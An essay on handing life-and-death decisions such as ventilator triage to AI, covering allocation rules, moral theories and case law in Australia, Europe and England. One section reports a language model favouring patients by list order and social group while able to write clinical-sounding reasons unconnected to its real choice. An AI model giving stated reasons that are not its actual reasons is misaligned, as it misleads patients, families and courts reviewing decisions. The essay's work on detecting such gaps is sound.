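# Delegating life-and-death decisions to artificial intelligence: law, moral standards and disagreement

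## What is handed over when a machine decides who lives or dies?

To delegate a decision is to give another party the power to make it, while perhaps remaining answerable for the outcome. In medicine, transport and war, people now delegate to computers some parts of life-and-death decisions, meaning choices that determine whether a particular person lives or greatly change the odds. Transplant services use a computed score to rank patients waiting for a liver. Engineers program how a self-driving car moves when a crash is imminent and every manoeuvre endangers somebody. Researchers have proposed software that predicts which treatment patients who can no longer choose would have wanted. Armed forces use software to pick out targets, and an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks them without further human action. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists "donor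 organ will be given to another patient" and "target identified and engaged" among the outputs of such systems, next to a restaurant recommendation. The three outputs are technically much alike, because each is a label or a ranking that a system produces from data.

An invented case helps show what is handed over to the machine. A hospital has one free ventilator, a device that breathes for a patient, and two patients who will almost certainly die without it. Anna arrived first. Her organs are working fairly well, but she has cancer that has spread, and her doctors expect her to live less than a year even if she survives this illness. Ben arrived an hour later. He is sicker than Anna today, but if he survives, he probably has decades to live.

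Choosing between patients is triage, which *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* defines as sorting patients by the severity of their injuries to save as many lives as possible with limited resources. That definition includes a moral standard, saving the most lives, but there are other standards.

### Four acts

Before a nurse connects either patient, somebody has to choose a moral standard, the test for whether one choice is better than another. Somebody has to turn that standard into a rule or score definite enough to apply. Somebody then applies it to Anna and Ben, and somebody carries out the result.

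New York's plan for an influenza pandemic gives these jobs to different people. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) set the standard of saving the most lives, where survival means getting through the acute episode, whatever happens years later. With the help of clinical workgroups, the task force turned this standard into exclusion criteria and four colour codes: red for highest priority, yellow for intermediate priority, blue for patients who get no ventilator during a shortage, and green for those who do not need one. A triage officer or committee that never meets the patient reads the attending physician's data and assigns the colour. Ward staff carry out the decision, which can mean taking a ventilator away from a patient whose scheduled assessment shows no improvement.

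The University of Pittsburgh (2020) wrote a rival policy, which aims to save both lives and years of life. Most of these policies rely on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points for dysfunction, so a higher total means a sicker patient. To compare the policies, suppose Anna scores 6 and Ben 9. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, translated eight allocation strategies into computer code, and four of them treat the pair as follows.

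| Rule | Anna | Ben | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | SOFA 6: high priority | SOFA 9: intermediate priority | Anna |
| University of Pittsburgh, as Walsh and colleagues coded it (fewer points come first) | 2 points, plus 4 for the cancer: 6 | 3 points | Ben |
| Lottery | even chance | even chance | whoever wins the draw |
| First come, first served | arrived first | arrived later | Anna |

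The reversal between the first two rows does not arise just because the patients are invented. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) compared the guidelines of 26 states and found that a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and an illness likely to kill within a year would have high priority in New York but only intermediate priority in neighbouring Pennsylvania.

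Writing the rule is itself a moral act, and easy to overlook. Piscitello and colleagues describe a broad consensus among physicians, ethicists and medical societies that ventilators should do the greatest good for the greatest number. Yet the state guidelines contained six scoring mechanisms for adults and eight ways to break an initial tie. The goal of saving years of life does not determine that a spreading cancer should count for four points against a patient, so someone had to choose that number. Which policy would have saved the most people is an empirical question. Walsh and colleagues ran each of their eight strategies 10,000 times on the records of 2,365 New York patients from spring 2020, but they have reserved the survival results for a separate publication.

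A machine can take over any of the four acts. So far, only a proof of concept exists for choosing the standard. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) used a language model (a program trained on text that reads and writes ordinary prose) to play panels of six characters, including a consequentialist, a virtue ethicist and an intensive-care nurse. Each panel debated four policies for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients in a region, then voted by secret ballot. Two panels that differed in two members chose the same policy, which ranks patients by prognosis, breaks ties with a weighted lottery, and never withdraws a ventilator to give it to someone else. The arguments and voting coalitions changed with the membership. Zohny had written the four policies beforehand, so a person still set the options.

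People have also delegated rule-writing to machines in research. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021), people set the aim of maximising lives saved, and an algorithm derived triage guidelines from data. The researchers kept the guidelines simple enough to read because, they argued, the public must be able to debate them.

Most systems in use take over the application of the rule. This step is the natural place to start because hospitals had made it nearly mechanical before AI arrived, and 24 of the 26 state guidelines recommended an objective scoring system. Many people at the bedside would also be glad to hand it over. *Ethics Education in COVID-19* reports that some preclinical medical students, when considering ventilator allocation, asked for automatic risk scores and wanted the guilt taken off the treating physician.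 Carrying out the result is the step machines perform least often in hospitals, where it would mean software switching a ventilator on or off, but it is built into self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

Engineers have long split tasks this way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Their scheme starts when a case comes in. The choice between New York's standard and Pittsburgh's, which determines what happens to Anna and Ben, comes before that.

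### Where the moral choice sits

The simplest machine that could make these decisions runs a fixed formula written by people, such as SOFA. Anybody can check the addition, and the moral choices are in the weights, the cut-offs and how a policy uses the total. Some of those choices were made for a different purpose. According to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis*, SOFA's designers meant it to describe how badly organs are failing, not mainly to predict death. Triage policies nevertheless use it for prediction.

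The choice of formula also matters. An expert panel revised SOFA in 2025, and *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (Ono, Uchino and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new scores for 134,528 intensive-care admissions in Japan. Among patients with identical totals on the new score, 9.0% of those whose old score was at least two points higher than the new one died in intensive care, compared with 5.0% of those whose old score was at least two points lower. Two patients can therefore tie under one formula but differ markedly in their risk of dying, and a hospital that updates its software may change who gets priority without anyone reconsidering the ethics.

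A second kind of machine is a predictor trained on data. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets its weights by finding patterns in the records of past patients, and the predictor uses them to estimate, say, the chance that Ben leaves hospital alive. *Transformative Potential of AI in Healthcare* describes predictors that estimate the risk of severe illness so that staff can rank patients and distribute ventilators. People still make the moral choice when they pick the outcome to predict. A predictor of survival to discharge will tend to favour Anna, and a predictor of survival at five years will favour Ben. A developer might choose whichever outcome the hospital happened to record. Müller adds that many learned systems are opaque, meaning that neither the user nor the programmer knows which patterns produced the output, so a bias in the old records can pass unnoticed into the new ranking.

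With a language model, the moral choice may have no fixed place. The triage officer could type in a description of Anna and Ben and ask who should get the ventilator. Unless the prompt states a standard, the answer depends on one that came from training and that nobody at the hospital chose. Two studies offer some evidence of what such standards look like. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models kidney-transplant cases in which one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to the illness. The models rated that patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale), but most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly preferred to draw lots. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that 11 models ranked justice above benefit to the patient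 and interpreted justice mostly as equal distribution, less often as priority for greater need.

Drawing lots is a respectable standard, and New York uses it to choose between equals. The choices that Gandhi and Balas (2026) report in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* are harder to defend. In October 2025 they gave an OpenAI model, gpt-5-chat-latest, 30,618 choices between two patients. Each prompt stated that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. The model picked the patient listed first 76.6% of the time, where a fair coin would have done so about half the time. After correcting for order, Gandhi and Balas estimated that the model would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise identical white patient in 80.7% of cases, and a patient in a high-status occupation over an hourly worker in 30.5%. The choices were about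 care places and grants, not ventilators, and the study tested one model at one date. Someone could defend favouring disadvantaged groups as a policy, but nobody had adopted that policy here, and no policy explains the preference for the patient listed first.

American administrative law, the body of rules under which expert agencies exercise power for the legislature, deals with a similar worry. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that Congress may give power to an agency only with an "intelligible principle", that the agency must give its true reasons, and that courts can review what it did. Caputo is writing about the regulation of AI, but the comparison also applies to hospitals. A hospital supplies a principle when it tells a program to apply New York's colour codes, but not when it asks a language model who should live.

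### Advice, approval and automation

How much of the decision is delegated also depends on what happens after the program produces its output. If the program only advises, the triage officer sees "Ben" on the screen and considers this along with everything else. If the hospital requires human approval, nothing happens until the officer presses a button to confirm. If the decision is automated, the ventilator goes to Ben without anyone weighing the case.

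In practice, approval can be much closer to automation than to advice, even though it resembles advice on paper. An officer can approve a file without reading it, and one with forty files and ten minutes will not read them all. Advice can also become close to automation if nobody ever departs from it. A system's label is therefore not very informative unless we also know how much time, information and freedom to refuse the person has.

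Proposals for hospital use set limits according to how much harm an error could cause. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* would let intensive-care staff use language models to draft documents if they review the text, and to summarise cases or guidelines if a clinician validates the result. It places triage, prognosis and ventilator settings in its highest risk tier, where errors may be irreversible, and would allow the models to be used for these only in supervised research or pilot projects.

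### Three meanings of "the right decision"

People who ask whether the machine made the right decision may mean by "right" that the law permits the decision, that it has the best result, or that somebody made it for good reasons. One decision often meets all three standards, but it may not when several patients need the only ventilator.

Suppose that New York's rule has the force of law and the hospital follows it. Anna gets the ventilator and dies on the third day, while Ben, who would have recovered, dies without it. The decision was lawful, the officer acted on good reasons given what anyone knew that night, and the result was the worst one available. (New York's actual guidelines are voluntary, and the task force warned that a court might not accept compliance with them as a defence.)

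Now suppose the officer recognises Ben as an old friend and gives him the ventilator for that reason. Ben recovers, and Anna would have died even with the ventilator. The result could not have been better, but the officer chose for a bad reason and broke the rule.

Or the hospital may adopt Pittsburgh's points after long and honest deliberation, because it wants to save as many years of life as it can. It has good reasons and perhaps good results, but it may still be in legal trouble. Walsh and colleagues report that guidance from the US health department in 2022 led several states to revise their triage plans to comply with federal law against discrimination. They think criteria based on existing illness may draw similar objections, particularly where no individual prediction of survival supports them.

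A hospital can test a predictor by counting survivors, but this measures only results. A predictor may do well on this test even if it ranks Ben first because its training data contained hardly any patients like Anna.

### Three families of moral theory

Disputes over which standard to choose usually draw on one of three traditions in moral philosophy.

Consequentialism judges a choice by its results, and utilitarianism, its best-known form, adds up the good and harm to everyone affected. It does not by itself favour Anna or Ben, because the answer depends on whether one counts lives, which favours Anna, or years of life, which favours Ben. It also does not require a new calculation for each patient. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* offers staff a staged algorithm that starts with the chance of survival and the length of treatment, and concedes that strict case-by-case utilitarianism would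 lead to different choices.

Deontology, the ethics of duties and limits, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about a better result. Its most famous source, Immanuel Kant, argued that one must never treat a person merely as a means. If Anna were already on the ventilator, many deontologists would refuse to take it from her to give it to Ben, whereas a consequentialist sees no difference in principle between withdrawing a treatment and withholding it.

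The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known modern form of contractualism, the view that moral rules should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' objections one by one rather than adding them up. Ben can object that New York's rule ignores the decades he stands to lose, and Anna can object that Pittsburgh's rule counts her cancer as a reason to let her die now. Contractualists would choose the rule whose strongest objection is easiest to answer.

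## Does a machine's output count as a decision in law?

Suppose the hospital's software gives the ventilator to Anna, and Ben's family goes to court. A judge reviewing a public body's actions usually starts from a decision, an act by which somebody with legal power settled the matter. If nobody at the hospital thought about Ben, it is unclear whether anybody made a decision. Australian judges disagreed about this in a case about interest on unpaid tax.

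### The letter that nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed several tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the Office to cancel the interest. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) records that the request went to an officer in Hobart, Ian Celantano, who spoke to Pintarich by telephone. According to Celantano's note of the call, the Office wanted Pintarich to pay the tax itself, $821,762.75, while it considered whether to cancel the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "be all over and done with". He asked for that in writing to take to his bank.

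Celantano typed some details into one of the hundreds of templates that the Office kept. The system generated a letter bearing the Deputy Commissioner's name, and it went out on 8 December from another location. In it, the Office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Celantano had not read the letter and could not explain at trial how the sentence about interest had got into it. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on the last permitted day. The Office later demanded another $344,604.90.

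Pintarich argued that in December 2014 the Office had used its power to cancel the interest, and that it could not use the power again to reach a harsher result. All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, offered to settle the whole debt, but he lost by two to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that a decision to cancel interest requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. The letter did not reflect any such conclusion, because Celantano wrongly believed that he could not cancel more than $75,000 and so had never considered whether Pintarich deserved it. The majority took their test from a refugee case about when a tribunal member's conclusion became final, where nobody doubted that he had reached one. They accepted that their ruling might seem unfair and might make official letters harder to rely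 on, but thought the situation "unlikely to arise very often".

Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He reasoned that an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread has still made a decision. On the majority's approach, an agency could disown a letter by pointing out that its wording differed from what its officer had in mind. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, since departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions and involved people only on review.

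Kerr's argument about reliance seems stronger than the majority's, but the majority have a point about power. Parliament let officials cancel interest only if they were satisfied of certain things, and no official had been. Courts can deal with that by treating the decision as made and then holding it invalid, but the Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue this. On appeal, Pintarich tried to rely on contract and on estoppel (a rule that can stop someone going back on a statement that another person has acted on), but the court did not let him because he had not raised them at trial. Someone in his position might therefore still use either one to hold an agency to its word. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that the High Court, Australia's highest, declined to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

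### What depends on there being a decision

The software at a public hospital might send Ben's family a message that he will get the ventilator, and they might then turn down a transfer to another hospital. On the majority's reasoning, if the message expressed nobody's conclusion, the hospital has not yet decided and can still give the ventilator to Anna. The family cannot rely on the message in law unless contract, estoppel or some other rule helps them.

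Whether there was a decision also affects what a court can review and set aside. If software ranks a patient last but no decision exists in law, an official must still make one. Pintarich got fresh consideration in 2015 and 2016, and a partial reduction, but Ben would be dead by the time a court found that nobody had decided his case.

One precedent discussed in the judgment closely resembles the case of the two patients. Two organisations had each asked a shire in Western Australia for permission to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The state's Court of Appeal held that when the shire granted one application, it also decided to refuse the other, even without considering it separately. The majority in *Pintarich* distinguished this ruling, which concerned the right to seek review, but did not reject it. With one ventilator and two patients, a decision in favour of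 Anna would also be a decision against Ben, but somebody must still have made the decision in favour of Anna.

*Pintarich* concerned a template that failed to carry out a person's intention, not a machine that chooses. The majority also called their formula a general statement that might not apply to every issue. Citing the case as holding that an AI system's ranking can never be a decision would therefore overstate it, but it leaves enough doubt that an agency would want a statute before relying on such a ranking.

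### How legislators supply the missing mind

Australian law usually handles this with a deeming provision, a clause that treats something as true for legal purposes whether or not it is. Section 495A of the Migration Act lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each result as the minister's own decision. Section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act, which Kerr cited, does much the same for an agency.

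The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, now treats this as standard. According to OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express statutory authority, and the statute must nominate, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions that authorise computers to decide. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report that there were 46 by 2024 in their submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*.

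Deeming a computer's decision to be an official's gives a court somebody to hold answerable and something to review, but it does not make anybody think about the case. This matters when a statute requires the official to consider something. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) discusses *Tickner v Chapman*, in which an Australian minister had to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women held sacred, but relied on a summary instead. The judges held that he had to consider the representations himself. A clause deeming a computer's decision to be the minister's would not obviously satisfy that duty, though much would depend on its wording.

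The Australian government's 2026 bill on disability support tries to close this gap by statute. The National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. As introduced, the bill would let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs even for actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming "a state of mind". Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorises automated discretion. The government's stated aim is better and faster service. The clause does not depend on software having mental states, since Parliament can give an output the same legal effect as an official's opinion. But the law required an official's opinion so that somebody would look at the individual, and the clause allows the same legal effect without anyone doing so. The amendments that the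 government moved in the Senate on 18 August 2026, as summarised in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), do not address automation.

Germany's legislators set almost the opposite limit. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether they are met, in matters such as grading an examination, where courts defer to the authority's view. The Act also requires an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant facts that the person concerned supplies and the automatic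 process would miss.

By analogy, software could apply New York's colour codes to a SOFA total, because a total of 9 leads to only one colour, but it could not decide on its own whether to make an exception for Ben. A legislature that wants full automation can get around the German rule by removing the discretion first, replacing "consider how long the patient is likely to live" with "add four points for metastatic cancer". The software then exercises no judgment, but people have settled the hard question in advance for every patient, including those they did not foresee.

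English case law comes close to the German position. An official with discretion may adopt a policy but must remain willing to depart from it. Following the policy blindly "fetters" the discretion, which is unlawful. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, infers that fully automating a discretionary power may be unlawful and that AI may have to be confined to helping the person who holds the power. He also acknowledges that applying a policy consistently is part of good administration, and that software is good at it. He thinks any public body must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide by machine at all. The rule that generally lets officials act in a minister's name does not necessarily extend to software.

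### Reform in Australia

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool that became mandatory in Australian aged care in November 2025. Human assessors collect information about an older person, and the tool sets a level of funding that they cannot override. Many people who sought reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower classification, and the health department received 834 requests for internal review. Unlike the officer in *Pintarich*, the assessors may well reach a conclusion, but it has no legal effect.

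By July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to make the tool support, not replace, the assessors' professional judgment, but the lower house had not passed it. The government had also asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for all federal agencies. That work has been slow. A royal commission called for such a framework in 2023, after investigating "Robodebt", an unlawful automated scheme that wrongly assessed at least 450,000 Australians as owing the government money. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), from the Attorney-General's Department, records that a public consultation closed in January 2025 and that the department was still considering what to do that August.

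On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal agencies, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards.

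Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains that from 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. People cannot challenge an automated decision they do not know about, and at present they often have no way to find out. In October 2025 the information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* reports that only 17% disclosed in the information they must publish that they used automation in decisions, and that none had published a policy on it.

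### When a score is already the decision

European data protection law approaches the matter from the side of the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly seriously. There are exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. (Whether people have a moral right to a human decision is a separate question.)

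The rules are stricter for health data. A fully automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case with safeguards. Ben, sedated and struggling to breathe, cannot consent. A European hospital that wanted software alone to allocate its ventilators would therefore need such a law.

The hospital might reply that its software only produces a score and that a person decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar argument in *SCHUFA* in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that somebody will repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating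 the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA could then decline to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The Court therefore looked at what settles the outcome in practice, which is closer to Kerr's approach than to the majority's in *Pintarich*, although the two courts were answering different legal questions. The ruling suggests that in triage, a software company's ranking could itself be the decision if doctors almost never depart from it. How strongly they must rely on it is still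 open, and a doctor who departs from the ranking in one case out of five is harder to classify than the bank.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because, according to an automated credit assessment, her finances were too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, because she could not understand it, and neither is a detailed account of every step. It may be enough to tell her to what extent changes in her personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

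An explanation of this kind could help Ben's family. They would want to know whether a lower organ-failure score would have put him in the same group as Anna, or whether no change in his condition would have mattered because the software had excluded him for another reason.

The United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the EU but has loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction in Article 22 with permission to automate significant decisions, provided that people receive information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The tighter restriction still applies to sensitive data, including health data, so hospitals gain less freedom than lenders. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which should include a decision that an officer approves without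 looking at the file.

The EU may move in the same direction, but less far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before the proposal becomes law.

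### Whose reasons are they?

An explanation of how a system used somebody's data may not state the reasons for a decision. Sales explains that English law has no general duty to give reasons, but a statute may impose one, and courts infer one where fairness requires it. In *Doody*, a case about how long prisoners must serve, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working", which is an awkward standard to apply to a decision made by a machine without a mind.

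An official who had to give reasons at the time of a decision ordinarily cannot change or add to them later, because even honest people tend to fit their account to the challenge they now face. Where nobody gave reasons at the time, courts have sometimes accepted a later explanation. Sales thinks they should be more willing to do so for automated decisions, since requiring reasons immediately could make a system much slower. He thinks judges should still examine late reasons closely, especially if the responsible official cannot personally explain the output.

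Whether an explanation written afterwards states the real reasons depends on how it is connected to the output. With a fixed formula, the connection is easy to check. If a program reports an hour later that Ben came second because his SOFA score was 9 and Anna's was 6, anyone can look up the scores and repeat the comparison, so the delay does no harm.

A language model can also write a fluent paragraph about Ben's prognosis, whether or not his prognosis affected the choice. The model that Gandhi and Balas tested tended to favour whichever patient the prompt listed first. A judge could not have detected this from a paragraph citing clinical need.

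The approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests a way to check a model's stated reason. If the stated reason is Ben's organ-failure score, a tester can lower the score and run the case again, then restore it and list Ben first. If the answer changes with the order but not with the score, the text gives a possible justification for the choice, but not the actual reason for it. The check is imperfect because a language model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. The tester therefore needs many runs, and these show the model's tendency, not the cause of a particular output.

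Pasquale argues that even accurate machine-generated reasons would often be inadequate, because the law requires a person to do the thinking. He discusses a plan in Nevada to use a Google system in appeals over unemployment benefits. The system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, with its analysis. The state hoped this would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agrees signs the ruling. If the referee disagrees, they revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy, so agreeing is less trouble. The reasons would be written before the referee signs, so formally they do not come after the decision, but the outcome may already be settled when the referee starts reading.

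The obvious reply is that judges have long signed opinions drafted by their clerks. Pasquale answers that a clerk, unlike a language model, understands what a ruling will do to somebody, and that in any case the law may require the decision-maker to consider the arguments personally. The first argument has little force in routine cases, and Pasquale accepts automation where the stakes are low and the facts simple, as when a driver is filmed going through a red light. That exception does not cover the choice between Anna and Ben, where the stakes are high. The second argument is stronger, at least where a statute names the person who must consider the arguments. But this duty is difficult to enforce, because a court sees the signed document and not whether the signer spent only five minutes on it.

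Machines may keep better records than people. Sales points out that designers can build automated systems to leave a good audit trail. In *Pintarich* there was no evidence of which template Celantano had chosen, and he could not reconstruct how the letter came to include the interest. A hospital could log the data about Ben, the version of the software, the rule it applied and the ranking it produced before anybody knew that his family would sue. The log would contain the reasons if the software used a fixed formula, and would at least let an expert rerun the case if the system were opaque. Sales suggests that courts could require a public authority to explain how its system works when there are signs that the system is going wrong across many cases, because the authority holds the information and the family does not.

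## When is a choice between lives right in law?

Even if a court accepts that the software's ranking was a decision and has a full log of how it came about, the court must still ask whether the law allowed anyone to prefer Anna to Ben. Judges have rarely had to rule on choices between lives, and the best-known rulings concern a lifeboat, newborn twins and a statute about hijacked aircraft.

### The lifeboat and the twins

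In July 1884 an English yacht sank in a storm far out at sea, leaving Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a third sailor named Brooks and seventeen-year-old Richard Parker in an open boat. After nearly three weeks with almost nothing to eat or drink, Dudley and Stephens killed Parker. The three men fed on his body until a ship picked them up four days later. The jury found, according to an excerpt from Michigan State University, that there was no appreciable chance of saving anyone unless somebody died to feed the rest, but no greater need to kill the boy than any of the men. It also found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that Parker was so weak that he would probably have died first.

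In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the judges of the Queen's Bench Division held unanimously that killing Parker was murder. The consequentialist case for the killing was strong, since three people lived and Parker had little time left. Lord Coleridge, the Chief Justice, accepted that the law lets people kill an attacker in self-defence, but Parker had threatened nobody. Coleridge relied on Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century authority, who had written that a man ordered to kill an innocent person or be killed "ought rather to die himself".

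Coleridge also asked who would judge such a necessity, and how anyone could compare the value of lives, whether by strength, intellect or something else. The person who stood to gain would decide, and here the men had picked the youngest and weakest. Another judge, Grove, pointed out that if no ship had come, the same principle would have let two of the survivors kill the third, and then the stronger of those two kill the weaker. Drawing lots would apparently not have helped the men's defence either. Coleridge agreed with an American court that sailors had had no right to throw passengers overboard, but he found it strange that the court thought a ballot the proper way to choose the victims.

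The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

English judges did permit a killing in 2000, when they allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins. Brooke (2015), one of the three judges who heard the case, recalls it in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case*. The twins, whom the court called Jodie and Mary, were born in Manchester that August. Mary was alive only because Jodie's heart pumped blood to both of them through a shared artery. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment, *Re A (Minors)* (2000), Jodie would survive the operation but Mary would be killed by it. Without it, both would die within about six months. Their parents, devout Catholics, refused consent.

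All three judges held that the surgeons could operate, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to defending Jodie, because Mary, though innocent, was killing her sister. Lord Justice Robert Walker thought that the operation served the interests of both girls and that Mary's death would not be its purpose. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, which requires that the act is needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, that it goes no further than reasonably necessary, and that the harm done is not disproportionate to the harm avoided. He answered Coleridge's question about who selects the victim by saying that nobody had to in this case, because Mary's own condition had already marked her out for an early death.

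That answer limits the case, which Ward confined to circumstances in which one person cannot survive independently at all and her continued existence will soon kill the other. A pedestrian on a pavement is not in Mary's position, and neither is Ben, whose illness takes nothing from Anna. *The greater good* criticises the court for making the preservation of life its guiding principle, and would base necessity on human rights and democracy instead. The concern about democracy has some force, since judges who can permit a killing by balancing evils are making a rule that Parliament never considered.

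Most ventilator decisions are different, because a hospital that gives the machine to Anna fails to save Ben but does not kill him. English law rarely punishes someone who has to choose between patients for failing to save one of them. In *Bland* (1993), the House of Lords also treated withdrawing life support as an omission, but the patient in that case no longer benefited from treatment. *Bland* did not settle the harder case of taking a ventilator away from a patient who does benefit so that someone else can have it.

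### The airliner ruling

After the attacks of September 2001, the German parliament passed a law allowing the defence minister, as a last resort, to order the air force to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, because the constitution did not let the federation use military weapons for this kind of disaster relief, and because the provision violated the right to life together with human dignity when innocent people were on board.

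The dignity argument holds that the state must never treat a person as a "mere object". Passengers on a hijacked plane can no longer control what happens to them. If the state shoots down the plane to save people on the ground, it uses the passengers' deaths as a means of rescue and decides unilaterally whether they will live. It thereby withdraws its protection from people who are themselves victims.

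The court rejected each of the replies from the government's side. One was that passengers consent when they board, which the court called an entirely preposterous fiction. Another was that the passengers are "doomed anyway". The judges answered that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that people on the ground can seldom be sure the passengers are doomed. Pilots and cabin crew had told the court that a minister would be acting on suspicion, with minutes to decide and poor information from the cockpit. The state also could not rely on its duty to protect the people in the target building, because it may fulfil that duty only by means the constitution allows.

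The ruling does not forbid every killing that saves lives. If only the hijackers were on board, shooting would respect their dignity, because it would hold them to the consequences of their own choice, which they could reverse at any time. An empty aircraft raises no problem at all. (The provision fell in these cases too, for lack of federal power.)

The hardest objection to the ruling is that it may let more people die to preserve a distinction. If the plane hits a stadium, the passengers die too, and nobody has gained from the respect shown to them. A defender can answer that the constitution limits what the state may do to people and does not require it to minimise deaths by any available means. This answer is coherent, but it rests on deontology, and a consequentialist has no reason to accept it except as a safeguard against error.

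### The triage rulings

Fifteen years later, in December 2021, the same court decided a complaint by people with disabilities who feared that doctors would pass them over for scarce intensive-care beds during the pandemic. It found that the constitution's ban on disadvantaging anyone because of disability obliges parliament to act where lives are at risk, and that parliament had not done so (Federal Constitutional Court, *The legislator must take effective measures ensuring that persons with disabilities are*, 2021). Medical guidelines treated frailty and other illnesses as signs of a poor prognosis, and doctors could confuse these with disability or rely on stereotypes.

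The judges allowed doctors to consider a patient's likelihood of surviving the acute episode, but not longer-term survival. They repeated that dignity prohibits weighing life against life, but said that parliament may set criteria for allocating scarce treatment. Any criterion will favour some patients, but the two statements are consistent if a criterion may compare how likely treatment is to work and not what the patients' lives are worth. On that reading, Anna gets the ventilator under German principles, as she does in New York, and Pittsburgh's four points for metastatic cancer look unlawful. The court's definition of disability can include chronic illness if the impairment is serious and lasting.

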